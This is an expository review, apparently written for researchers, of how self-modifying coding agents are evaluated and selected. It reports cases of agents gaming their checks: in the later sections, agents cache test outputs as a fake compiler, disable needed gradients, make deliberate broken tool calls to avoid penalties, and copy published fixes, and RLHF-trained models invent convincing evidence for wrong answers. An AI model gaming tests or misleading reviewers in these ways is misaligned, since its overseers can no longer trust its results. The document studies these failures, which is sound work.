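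### Reused test data

A proposer that learns from scores can also absorb information about the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-back data is an unbiased estimate only if the choice of what to test did not depend on that data. Once one score influences the next proposal, the choice does depend on the data, even if nobody looks at the answers.

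*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a machine learning competition scores entries on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits sheets of random guesses, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random sheets would produce a combined entry that scores about 61 percent on those labels but 50 percent on any others, because the contestant has learned nothing about the problem. In general, k submissions can inflate the score on n labels by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

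Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The best score can rise by that margin only a limited number of times, so the contestant learns little about the labels. With a suitable margin, the worst-case error for k submissions and n test examples grows roughly in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), so even a huge number of submissions adds little error. Their practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference, a looser standard than PACE's.

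Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst check results from training data against the held-back data. If the two agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the method returns a value with random noise added.

The usual agent gate doesn't require edits to improve the score by any set margin, and many proposers read logs of the test tasks that the agent failed. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a guarantee for a gate based on error bounds, but one condition is that edits be evaluated on material separate from that used to generate them.

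### Why public benchmarks held up

This theory led researchers to expect serious overfitting on popular public benchmarks, but they found little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models' ranking barely changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new test. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which used data that the contestants had never been scored on. They too found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

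One reason, Blum and Hardt had suggested, is that researchers who check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) add in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that a test with many possible answers per question is harder to exploit than a yes-or-no test. This may also protect coding benchmarks, where random guessing almost never produces a working program.

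Kaggle contestants also learn from their scores, so learning from a reused test is not enough to cause serious overfitting. Agent loops differ mainly in using smaller tests. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k candidates and n test items, the worst-case error in the best score is at least proportional to √(log k / n), even if all the candidates are fixed in advance. Reducing the candidates from 10,000 to 80 makes this quantity about 1.5 times smaller, while reducing the test items from 10,000 to 40 makes it about 16 times larger. An agent loop is therefore more exposed to chance than a famous benchmark, even though it tries far fewer candidates.

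Tuning model settings is a closer comparison, because there too an automatic search often selects among similar candidates. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60 percent of runs and some in the rest.

### Harness evolution on fresh tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested a loop whose proposer does learn from results. In each of five rounds, a language model read the earlier harnesses and their outcomes and wrote the next one. The benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The search used 45 of them, the selection of the best harness used 10, and the final test used the remaining 34. Average success across three models was 63.2 percent with both the original and the evolved harness.

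They attribute this to overfitting, but there are other possible explanations. Ten tasks are far too few to identify the best of several similar harnesses. There may also have been little improvement to find, since single-attempt success rose only from 67.6 to 69.7 percent even when the loop searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. And a test on 34 tasks could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

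In that second experiment, the loop solved 79.0 percent of the tasks in at least one of its five rounds, while five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0 percent. A loop's best result on the tasks it searched may therefore reflect only the benefit of repeated attempts.

The same study found large gains in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On one set of 25 games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The revisions were meant to improve play in each game, and nobody tested whether they helped elsewhere. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on held-back tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including a rise from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. Its gate seems to have used the held-back tasks too, so they were not a fully independent test, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gain of 40 points.

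In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the gate and applied every update. Seven models wrote updates for agents on three benchmarks, and each model's updates produced a positive average gain on every benchmark. Accumulating unchecked edits is therefore not always harmful.

The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and the order changed between benchmarks. Qwen3-235B came first on software repair and last on tool use. A system that tallies which model drafts the best edits, as ShinkaEvolve does, would need a lot of data to learn anything reliable from differences this small.

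Lin and colleagues also found that agents often ignore their updates. Qwen3-32B, one of the weaker models, loaded at least one of its written skills in only 25 percent of attempts, compared with about 96 percent for the strongest model. A skill that the agent never loads cannot help it, but the agent's score still varies from run to run, so a gate that checks only the score will accept some unused skills by chance. A proposer that learns from the gate's decisions will then write more skills like them.

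## Edits whose benefits arrive late

A gate that scores each edit immediately can reject edits that would have helped later. Programmers often restructure code to make a later change possible, and the restructuring may improve nothing by itself or even break things for a while. An agent that learns from immediate scores will propose fewer such edits and more small fixes.

### A two-step example

Suppose the coding agent that solves 24 of its 40 tasks runs its planning, editing and testing steps in one long loop. One edit splits the loop into separate parts but breaks one task, so the score falls to 23. A second edit, which works only once the parts are separate, makes the agent test its code after every change, and the score rises to 28. Together, the two edits add four points.

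The usual gate rejects the restructuring, so the agent never tries the testing step. A looser gate might accept both, but a learner that credits each edit with the change in score would still record −1 for the restructuring and +5 for the testing step. It would rank the restructuring below an edit that did nothing, which would score 0. It would also overrate testing steps, which don't raise the score unless the restructuring comes first.

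Restructuring has an expected value of −1 + 5q, where q is the chance that a later edit delivers the gain, so it is worth doing only if q is above 20 percent. If each later proposal has a 10 percent chance of being the right follow-up, q is 19 percent after two more proposals and 65 percent after ten. The same edit is therefore worth making early in a run but not just before the end. A system that keeps old versions risks less, since it can go back to the agent that solved 24.

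A restructuring sometimes passes the gate by luck. If it changes the results on 10 tasks, and each change has a 0.45 probability of being an improvement, it lowers the score by one point on average but still raises it 26 percent of the time. PACE's stricter gate would accept the same restructuring about once in 600 tries.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tests how well a self-modifying agent's own benchmark score predicts the best score among its descendants, using every agent in a finished run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a SWE-bench subset and 0.38 on Polyglot. In SICA, a system that always edits its best agent so far, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.27. High-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants, and mediocre agents sometimes had strong ones.

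Their own system gives an agent credit for what its descendants achieve. It borrows the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley, meaning an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected performance of the best agent that its clade will contain when the budget runs out:

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every agent a′ in the final clade of a

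Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves. Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of this quantity would be enough to reproduce Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, under simplifying assumptions such as free proofs and repeatable tests. Nobody has exact knowledge, so the system estimates CMP from the tests run so far:

estimate = S / (S + F)

where S and F are the total successes and failures of all agents in the clade. This is an average, whereas the definition uses a maximum, so one brilliant descendant among many poor ones counts for too little. The system partly corrects for this by giving more tests to agents that are doing well.

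To choose which agent to modify next, it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing known successes against untried options. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws centre close to the estimate and scatter more widely when the clade has had few tests. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, so the choice becomes less random towards the end. A similar draw, using only an agent's own results, decides which agent to test next. The system creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

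In the two-step example, the restructured agent begins with 23 successes and 17 failures. Its parent's clade, which includes both agents, has 47 successes and 33 failures. Early in the run, the restructured agent's draw beats its parent's about 44 percent of the time, so it has a fair chance of a follow-up. If the follow-up then solves 28 of 40 tasks, the restructured agent's estimate rises from 57.5 to 64 percent, although its own score hasn't changed.

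The Darwin Gödel Machine could also select the restructured agent for further edits. Its selection rule favours agents with few children, so the restructured agent would have nearly twice its parent's weight. The two systems differ more after the follow-up succeeds, because only the clade rule then makes the restructured agent itself more likely to be chosen as the starting point for another edit.

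Neither system uses these results to learn which types of edit to propose. A system could do so by passing half of each gain back to the previous edit, the share that Whitacre and colleagues gave to the nearest ancestor in their lineage credit. The restructuring's credit would then rise from −1 to +1.5. But a useless edit that came just before a gain of five would receive 2.5, so the learner would need many lineages to distinguish edits that make later gains possible from those that merely precede them.

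### How strong the evidence is

The clade estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on the SWE-bench subset and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant to avoid a circular result. Both correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores and 0.44 for SICA's.

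Some of the mismatch may be noise. A score from a few dozen tasks is imprecise, which weakens its correlation with anything, while a clade's score pools more tests. Descendants also share inherited code, so one branch's performance can predict another's even if their ancestor was not especially good at making edits. An analysis of the original Darwin Gödel Machine logs that separated inheritance from editing skill found that children kept about 65 percent of a parent's measured lead, but better parents did not make better edits. An agent's score therefore helped predict where its descendants would start, but was of little use for predicting how much further they would get.

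A more direct test gives two agents the same starting code and compares how much each improves it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes one such test, in which an agent discovered by automated search and one designed by people each ran three times as the improver. The discovered agent finished at 0.780 and the designed agent at 0.782.

Wang and colleagues also compared the three complete systems, giving each 800 task evaluations:

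| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The scores are consistent with test sets of about 60 tasks, so each lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks and could easily be luck. The saving in computer time is much larger, but it probably comes more from scheduling than from clade credit. The new system runs edits and tests in parallel, while the older ones finish testing each new agent before moving on. The experiments used cheaper models and a limited number of tests, and cost about $5,000 in total for all three systems, compared with $22,000 for one original SWE-bench run.

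A longer run of 8,000 evaluations gives better evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine finds real improvements. The agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the final agent solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent.

The parallel testing makes an agent with few results look better than it is, because easy tasks finish first. Many agents solved their first ten tasks and then did worse, and the bias faded only after about 50 tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) also object in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that selecting tasks at random lets some agents score well by drawing easy ones. Their system tests every agent on the same 50 tasks and has a language model compare the agents' code before the results arrive. Without any clade credit, it reached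 31.1 percent on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, slightly better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine and with less compute. A model that reads the code could identify a promising restructuring before the agent's score improves, though it could also be wrong.

### Mutation rates that shrink too early

Evolutionary computation offers cleaner evidence that relying on immediate success can make a search too cautious. In an evolution strategy, a search method for numerical problems, each new candidate is the current one plus a random step. A classic rule lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of recent ones improved the result, and shortens them otherwise.

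Shortening the steps after failures usually works well, because small steps are good for refining a nearly finished solution. But in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, Rudolph (2001) proved that a search with this kind of rule can stay at a local optimum forever. From there, every small step fails, and only a jump to a distant, better region would succeed. Each failure shortens the steps and makes that jump less likely.

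In a constructed example, the better region starts 3 units to the right, and steps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single step reaches the region with probability 0.00135, so at a constant step length the search gets there after about 740 tries on average. If each failure instead shortens the steps by a fifth, the probability falls to about 0.00009 on the second try and 0.000001 on the third. The chance of ever reaching the better region is then about 1 in 700. Rudolph suggests adding occasional steps of a fixed typical size, which is a form of exploration floor.

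Rudolph studied a fixed adjustment rule. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, let selection set the mutation rate instead. They used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They first tried 15 fixed rates over about 15,000 generations. The best was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation, at which populations reached an average log₁₀ fitness of 14.5.

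When each program could pass on its own mutation rate, with small random changes, the rates settled far below the best one. In populations that began with a high rate, the rates fell past the best value, and average log fitness was only 4.6. In populations that began with a low rate, it was only 1.2.

Clune and colleagues pitted programs with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The latter won all 50 contests in under 40 generations, even though they could never improve. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful and lower fitness immediately, while the rare helpful ones take time to appear, so selection favoured the programs that avoided the immediate harm.

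Evolved mutation rates were close to the best ones in a simpler version of the problem, where every step towards a better solution was itself an improvement, but they fell much too low when programs had to pass through several worse versions first. The decline also reinforced itself, because fewer mutations meant a longer wait for the next success, during which programs with even lower mutation rates could take over.

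Selection can favour large changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes work by Earl and Deem on simulated proteins, in which larger changes became dominant when the environment shifted faster or further. A benchmark that changes often might similarly reward agents for larger edits.

Unlike random mutation, a language model can also foresee the follow-up and put both steps into one edit, so the gate evaluates only the gain of four. Wang and colleagues found an agent that had learned to make several modifications in a single turn. This works only if the agent can plan the whole sequence in advance, and a large combined edit can go wrong in more ways.

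### Inert code as protection

In genetic programming, a search breeds whole programs by swapping blocks of code between them, an operation called crossover. Most swaps that have an effect do damage. Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, argued that programs can gain protection by accumulating inert code, since a swap that lands in it does no harm. They defined a program's effective fitness as

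f_e = f × (1 − p_c × p_d × C_e/C_a)

where f is ordinary fitness, p_c is the chance that the program undergoes crossover, p_d is the chance that a swap in working code does damage, and C_e/C_a is the working share of the program's total length.

Suppose p_c is 0.8 and p_d is 0.75. A program with fitness 10 and no inert code has an effective fitness of 10 × 0.4 = 4. A second program has a fitness of 9, but four-fifths of its code is inert, so its effective fitness is 9 × 0.88 ≈ 7.9. The second program spreads about twice as fast because its copies are more likely to survive intact.

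To measure inert code, Nordin and Banzhaf replaced each instruction with one that does nothing and checked whether the program's output changed. In a population of 2,000 programs, total length eventually grew exponentially while the working part stayed short. Damaging swaps became less common after about generation 15. Selection had favoured programs that were hard to break, and also short working code, which may generalise better to new inputs. Penalising total length removed the inert code, but the penalty in that experiment was strong enough to stop the search from finding the best solution.

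Self-modifying agents face a related pressure, because an agent's line continues only if its modified copies still work. An analysis by He of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run found that the share of attempts that produced a working agent rose from 43 percent in the first half to 55 percent in the second. When the starting agent made every edit, the share fell from 42 to 23 percent. He compares the rise to the evolution of robustness against mutation. The result doesn't show that inert code was responsible, and the agents may have become better at editing themselves.

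These systems do sometimes contain inert code. One patch published by Wang and colleagues adds a function to repair errors automatically. If a software module is missing, the function only records that it "would attempt to install" it, and the code includes a comment that it skips the installation. Such code probably protects an agent less than it protects an evolved program, because a language model chooses where to edit instead of swapping blocks at random. But inert code is unlikely to lower the score, so an immediate test gives little reason to remove it.

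### Training on whether users accept edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described similar effects in its products. Its models edit users' code rather than their own, so this is evidence about learning from acceptance but not about self-modification.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

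0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25 percent. The simplified reward would suppress a suggestion with a 20 percent chance even if it could save the user an hour, though Cursor's real reward also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The resulting model, released in 2025, had learned to make 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. These figures imply about 1 percent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users apparently lost little from the reduction.

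*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking them. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward.

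Composer also learned another way to avoid negative reward. The team had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures.

Users currently give Composer feedback within about an hour of an edit. That is enough time to notice a crash, but often not enough to learn whether a restructuring made next month's work easier. Cursor does track whether edits remain in the codebase, and training raised that measure by 2.28 percent in a live comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent feedback on more complete results, which would give some delayed benefits time to appear.

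### When caution is right

Testing an edit costs much more than proposing it. In one setup that Fu and colleagues priced, drafting an edit cost $0.12 and testing the new agent on 50 tasks cost $6.00. At those prices, the ten further proposals that gave the restructuring a 65 percent chance of yielding a benefit would cost about $61, nearly all of it for testing. An agent that learns to avoid unpromising restructurings can spend that money on edits that are more likely to help.

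An accepted mistake can also last, because later agents inherit it and may build on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run, He found that a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6. The average effect of an edit also fell by 2.1 points every ten generations, as one would expect if the easy improvements ran out. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* describes the same logic in biology, where a population close to its best form in a stable environment has little to gain from further mutation.

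Accepting every temporary loss does not solve the problem. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine always built on its latest working agent, whatever its score, and it barely improved on SWE-bench in 80 iterations. Based on simulations of that run, He estimates that an edit kept without selection gained no more than about half a point on average.

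## Edits that pass incomplete tests or satisfy reviewers

Some bad edits pass by luck, but others pass because the evaluator reliably rewards something other than improvement. For example, SkillOpt's instruction to write static values in spreadsheets scores well no matter how many spreadsheets the developers test.

If an edit suits the grader but makes the agent worse for users, adding more tests of the same kind makes the edit more likely to pass. Suppose the edited version wins 70 percent of the tasks on which it and the original differ. The usual gate accepts the edit 81 percent of the time with 8 such tasks, and almost always with 80. PACE's stricter gate would typically accept it after about 40 such tasks, because the edit does raise the score.

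### Repairs that delete code

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem long before language models wrote patches. Their systems accept any edited version of a faulty program that passes every test, including at least one that the original failed. GenProg, one of the best-known systems, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues examined its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct patches for only 2 of the bugs.

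Part of the problem was that some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code, and ignored its output. Because of such mistakes, GenProg had no patch that really passed the tests for 37 of the 55 bugs.

The other patches did produce the right output on every test, but the tests covered too little. Of 110 such patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or inserting an early return. Disabling the misbehaving code may make the failing test pass, and the other tests won't reveal the loss if they barely use that code. Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security holes.

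Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. They also corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on those bugs. The better tests kept out the wrong patches, but GenProg found no correct ones, so it produced no patches. Its search space may have contained no correct patches for these bugs, or its search may have been too inefficient to find them.

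GenProg's search keeps programs that pass more tests, but it doesn't track which types of edit succeed, so it selected deletions without learning to prefer them. A model that proposes edits, if trained on GenProg's 110 test-passing patches, would have learned a strong preference for deletions, since 95 percent of those patches were deletions.

### Learning from human patches

*Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (Long and Rinard, 2016) describes Prophet, a repair system that learned which patches to prefer by studying human programmers' bug fixes. Long and Rinard trained its model on 777 fixes by the developers of eight open-source projects, using features of each fix such as the kind of change and how it used the program's variables. Given a new bug, Prophet generates candidate patches, ranks them by their estimated chance of being correct, and tests them in that order.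 To keep the evaluation fair, Long and Rinard never trained it on fixes from the project it was repairing.

One bug in the PHP interpreter shows how the ranking helps. The interpreter produced an error message that it should have suppressed. The correct patch puts a condition around the line that produces the message. A wrong patch returns from the function before reaching that line, which also suppresses the message but leaves the function's result unset. Both pass all 6,957 tests, because the test that exposes the bug doesn't check the result. Prophet's model ranks the wrong patch lower because the patch inserts a return before an assignment, a pattern the model had learned to penalise.

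Long and Rinard tested Prophet on 69 bugs from the GenProg collection, leaving out 36 entries that turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. Prophet could generate a correct patch for 19 of the 69. The table shows how often the first patch to pass the tests was correct when the system tried the same candidates in different orders.

| Order of testing | Bugs whose first test-passing patch was correct |
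|---|---|
| Prophet's learned ranking | 15 |
| Hand-written rules (an earlier system, SPR) | 11 |
| Likely location of the fault only | 8 |
| Random | 7 |

The tests were the same in every row, so the improvement came from Prophet's learned prior over edits. The prior helped because the examples it was learned from came from a better evaluator than the test suite. But it made up for only part of the tests' weakness. Prophet found test-passing patches for 39 bugs, but the first such patch was wrong for 24 of them.

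The human examples also biased Prophet against patches that only remove code, because few human fixes do that. In one of the 36 deliberate changes, the developers wanted to remove support for two-digit years. GenProg and Kali both produced the right patch by deleting the code, but Prophet ranked that patch too low.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted how many wrong patches pass the tests. For most of the programs, wrong patches that passed were hundreds of times, and sometimes a thousand times, as common as correct ones. For PHP, which has a much larger test suite, the ratio was only tens to one. At a ratio of 200 to one, a proposer that learned from every test-passing patch would be trained on 200 wrong examples for each correct one.

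They also gave the systems more types of edit and more places to apply them. The systems could then produce correct patches for more bugs, but they often fixed fewer. Testing took longer, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the search reached the right one. A self-modifying agent could have the same problem if it becomes more inventive while its tests stay the same.

### Solver settings that exploit bugs

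Algorithm configuration tunes a solver's parameters automatically. A tuner tries a combination of settings, measures how long the solver takes on sample problems, and uses the results to choose the next combination. Developers want correct answers quickly, but a tuner that measures only time will favour fast wrong answers as much as fast correct ones.

In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) recount a 2012 example involving Glucose, a program that determines whether a logical formula has a solution. Their tuner quickly found settings that seemed to set a new speed record on industrial problems, but the settings triggered a bug that made Glucose report some solvable formulas as unsolvable.

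They later reconstructed the failure with 12 runs of a tuner called SMAC. After 300 to 3,000 seconds, it found settings that looked better if Glucose's own answers were assumed to be correct. When a separate program checked the answers and penalised any settings that gave a wrong one, the typical score fell to the worst possible value.

Eggensperger and colleagues encountered many errors of this kind, even in commercial solvers. A crash can look like a very fast run unless the tuner detects it, and one solver reported a runtime close to negative infinity. Nobody can find all such bugs in advance, because a single solver can have about 10^86 possible combinations of settings. The researchers recommend checking every answer with separate code during tuning.

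Correct measurements can also mislead if the sample problems are unrepresentative. In one benchmark for the solver Lingeling, the tuning problems were those that existing solvers could finish in time, and the test problems were those they could not. Tuning made Lingeling faster on the tuning problems, but the improvement didn't carry over to the test problems. The rank correlation between the tuned settings' results on the two sets was 0.15. For another solver, on a benchmark with similar problems in both sets, the correlation was 0.99.

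SMAC learns from its results by fitting a statistical model that predicts performance from the settings, so a fast wrong answer makes similar settings look promising. This is close to an edit prior learned from a faulty signal. The reconstruction doesn't show how much the learning contributed, because a random search that kept the fastest settings might have found the same bug.

### Visible gains that hidden tests don't confirm

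*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the company Weco AI, measured the same problem in agents built on language models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each had 100 steps to improve a program. At each step the agent proposed edits and ran a visible test, and a search procedure used the scores to choose which version to edit next.

One set of tasks had 43 GPU kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation in a neural network. The visible test timed the kernel by itself, and a hidden test timed the training of a whole model that used it. The other set had 10 optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing, with a few visible test cases and more hidden ones. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

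| Model | GPU kernels | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These rates are for the basic agent; the averages across all versions of the agent were 73.8 percent on kernels and 46.8 percent on optimisation problems. On kernels, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

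This definition of reward hacking includes cases in which the agent exploits nothing. If a kernel takes up 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1 percent, which timing noise could hide. Other edits are plainly exploits, such as making a kernel faster by disabling the gradients that training needs or by making it work only for a few input sizes. Training speeds up little or not at all in any of these cases, but only the exploits suggest that the agent is doing something it should not.

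In another version, the agent reviewed its own history for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score reached a new high. The rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on kernels but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on the optimisation problems.

The models' weights stayed fixed, and the study did not track which types of edit they proposed. It therefore shows that bad edits were selected, not that the models learned to prefer them. Selection alone could explain the widening gap, since easy real improvements run out and later edits build on earlier exploits.

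*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same team, gave agents 30 tasks with larger programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests combine features as the written specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query.

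Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden results varied widely. These four programs show the range:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine C compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| C "compiler" that looks up stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

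In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a genuine compiler. It later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 developed the last compiler in the table against a suite of over 900 valid C programs. A compiler must also reject invalid programs, but the suite contained none. Almost all of the compiler's failures on the hidden tests came from accepting invalid programs. The incomplete suite could cause this flaw without any cheating by the model or its supervisors.

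The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and longer programs have more combinations of features that can fail for ordinary reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the effect comes from difficulty rather than exploits.

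SpecBench also tests selection when the agent has not learned which edits tend to be accepted. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes how agents in software repair tasks sometimes downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. The fix passed the tests and earned the reward, so training on successful attempts could turn this behaviour into a lasting habit. The developers had noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments and took steps against it.

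A downloaded fix may be correct, and the gate would then be right to accept the patch. But downloading fixes is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A proposer can therefore learn a bad habit from having correct edits accepted, if acceptance doesn't depend on how it found them.

### Code review by maintainers

Human reviewers can notice unreadable code or a missing feature that the tests overlook. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests of the SWE-bench benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

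The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the automatic tests. Some patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

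The models had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. They are also old by now, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its main advance over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so the models were also improving in ways that the tests don't measure. METR's study compares two evaluators but doesn't give an agent the chance to learn from either.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write a test to check one specific change, so the test may fail a different but equally valid solution. Because this error is also systematic, an agent could learn from such tests to avoid useful types of edit.

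Review on public projects is a weaker check than METR's experiment might suggest. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that agents had proposed to popular projects. Among the changes with any recorded review, 58.8 percent had reviews only from other agents, though maintainers may have read some of these changes without commenting.

The verdicts also depend on more than the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Peralta and colleagues that only 35.7 percent of rejected agent changes were clear failures by the agent. If an agent counted every rejection against the type of edit involved, most of what it learned from rejections could be wrong. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study that linked the way agents describe their changes to whether projects merge them. An agent might therefore raise its acceptance rate by changing only its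 descriptions. The link isn't evidence of deception, because a clear description also makes a good change easier to review.

Studies of accepted changes have had mixed results. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that, for bug fixes by agents, higher acceptance rates and faster merging did not consistently go with better code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' merged changes introduced bugs less often than people's, although the difference was statistically significant in only one quarter. Reviewers may miss a lot, but these studies give little sign that they let through worse code from agents than from people. The studies cover individual review decisions and don't show whether any agent learned from them.

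### Training on human approval

A model trained on approval may learn to make its work look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Reviewers then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

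For answers, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Wen and colleagues tried one built for this task and one trained on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the reviewers relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
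|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a reviewer wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled reviewers far less often.

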